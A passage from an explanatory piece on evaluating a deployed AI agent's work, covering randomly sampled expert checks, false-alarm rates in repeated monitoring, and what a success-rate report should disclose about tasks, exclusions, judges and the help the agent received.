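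The firm can test this before it hands the work over. It can have the agent also do some of the tasks that people currently keep, and ask experts to judge the agent's results without sending them to anyone else. It should pick these tasks at random, since managers who choose them will probably start with the ones they already trust the agent to do.

After that, the firm needs a small new sample every month or so. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Merad and colleagues describe a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the firm checks. Their version tracks the average over the whole history, so it reacts slowly. If staff reject 10% of the work for 20 months and then 30% for two months, the average rises only to 11.8%. Using only recent months makes a sudden decline easier to see.

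When overall success falls, the firm can recalculate it with the old task shares to see how much of the fall comes from the change in task mix.

### What a report should state

A report on an agent's success should give the result and the deployed share for each group of tasks, so that a reader with a different task mix can recombine them. It should also state:

- **The source of the tasks.** This includes the period, the version of the agent, what counted as one task, and how the evaluators drew the sample. "Tasks from our customers" could mean a random sample or twenty favourites.
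- **The exclusions at each stage.** The report should give the number of tasks before and after each stage and the rule for removing them. If 40 of 940 tasks dropped out because files were missing, readers can work out that the loss shifted the result by at most 4.3 points.
- **Who judged the work.** Readers need to know whether the judges would have used the work themselves, what question they answered, how often they disagreed and how the evaluators settled it. If a model did some of the judging, Arawjo's checklist adds its exact version and prompt, its correlation with the human judges, and the effective number of verdicts.
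- **The share left unjudged.** The report should say why these tasks have no verdict and give the lower and upper bounds alongside any single estimate.
- **The help the agent received.** Clearer instructions, extra attempts, files that a clerk tracked down and comments on a first draft all raise the success rate. The report should say how much of this staff provided and how long it took them, because a firm that gives its agent less help should expect less of its work to be acceptable.
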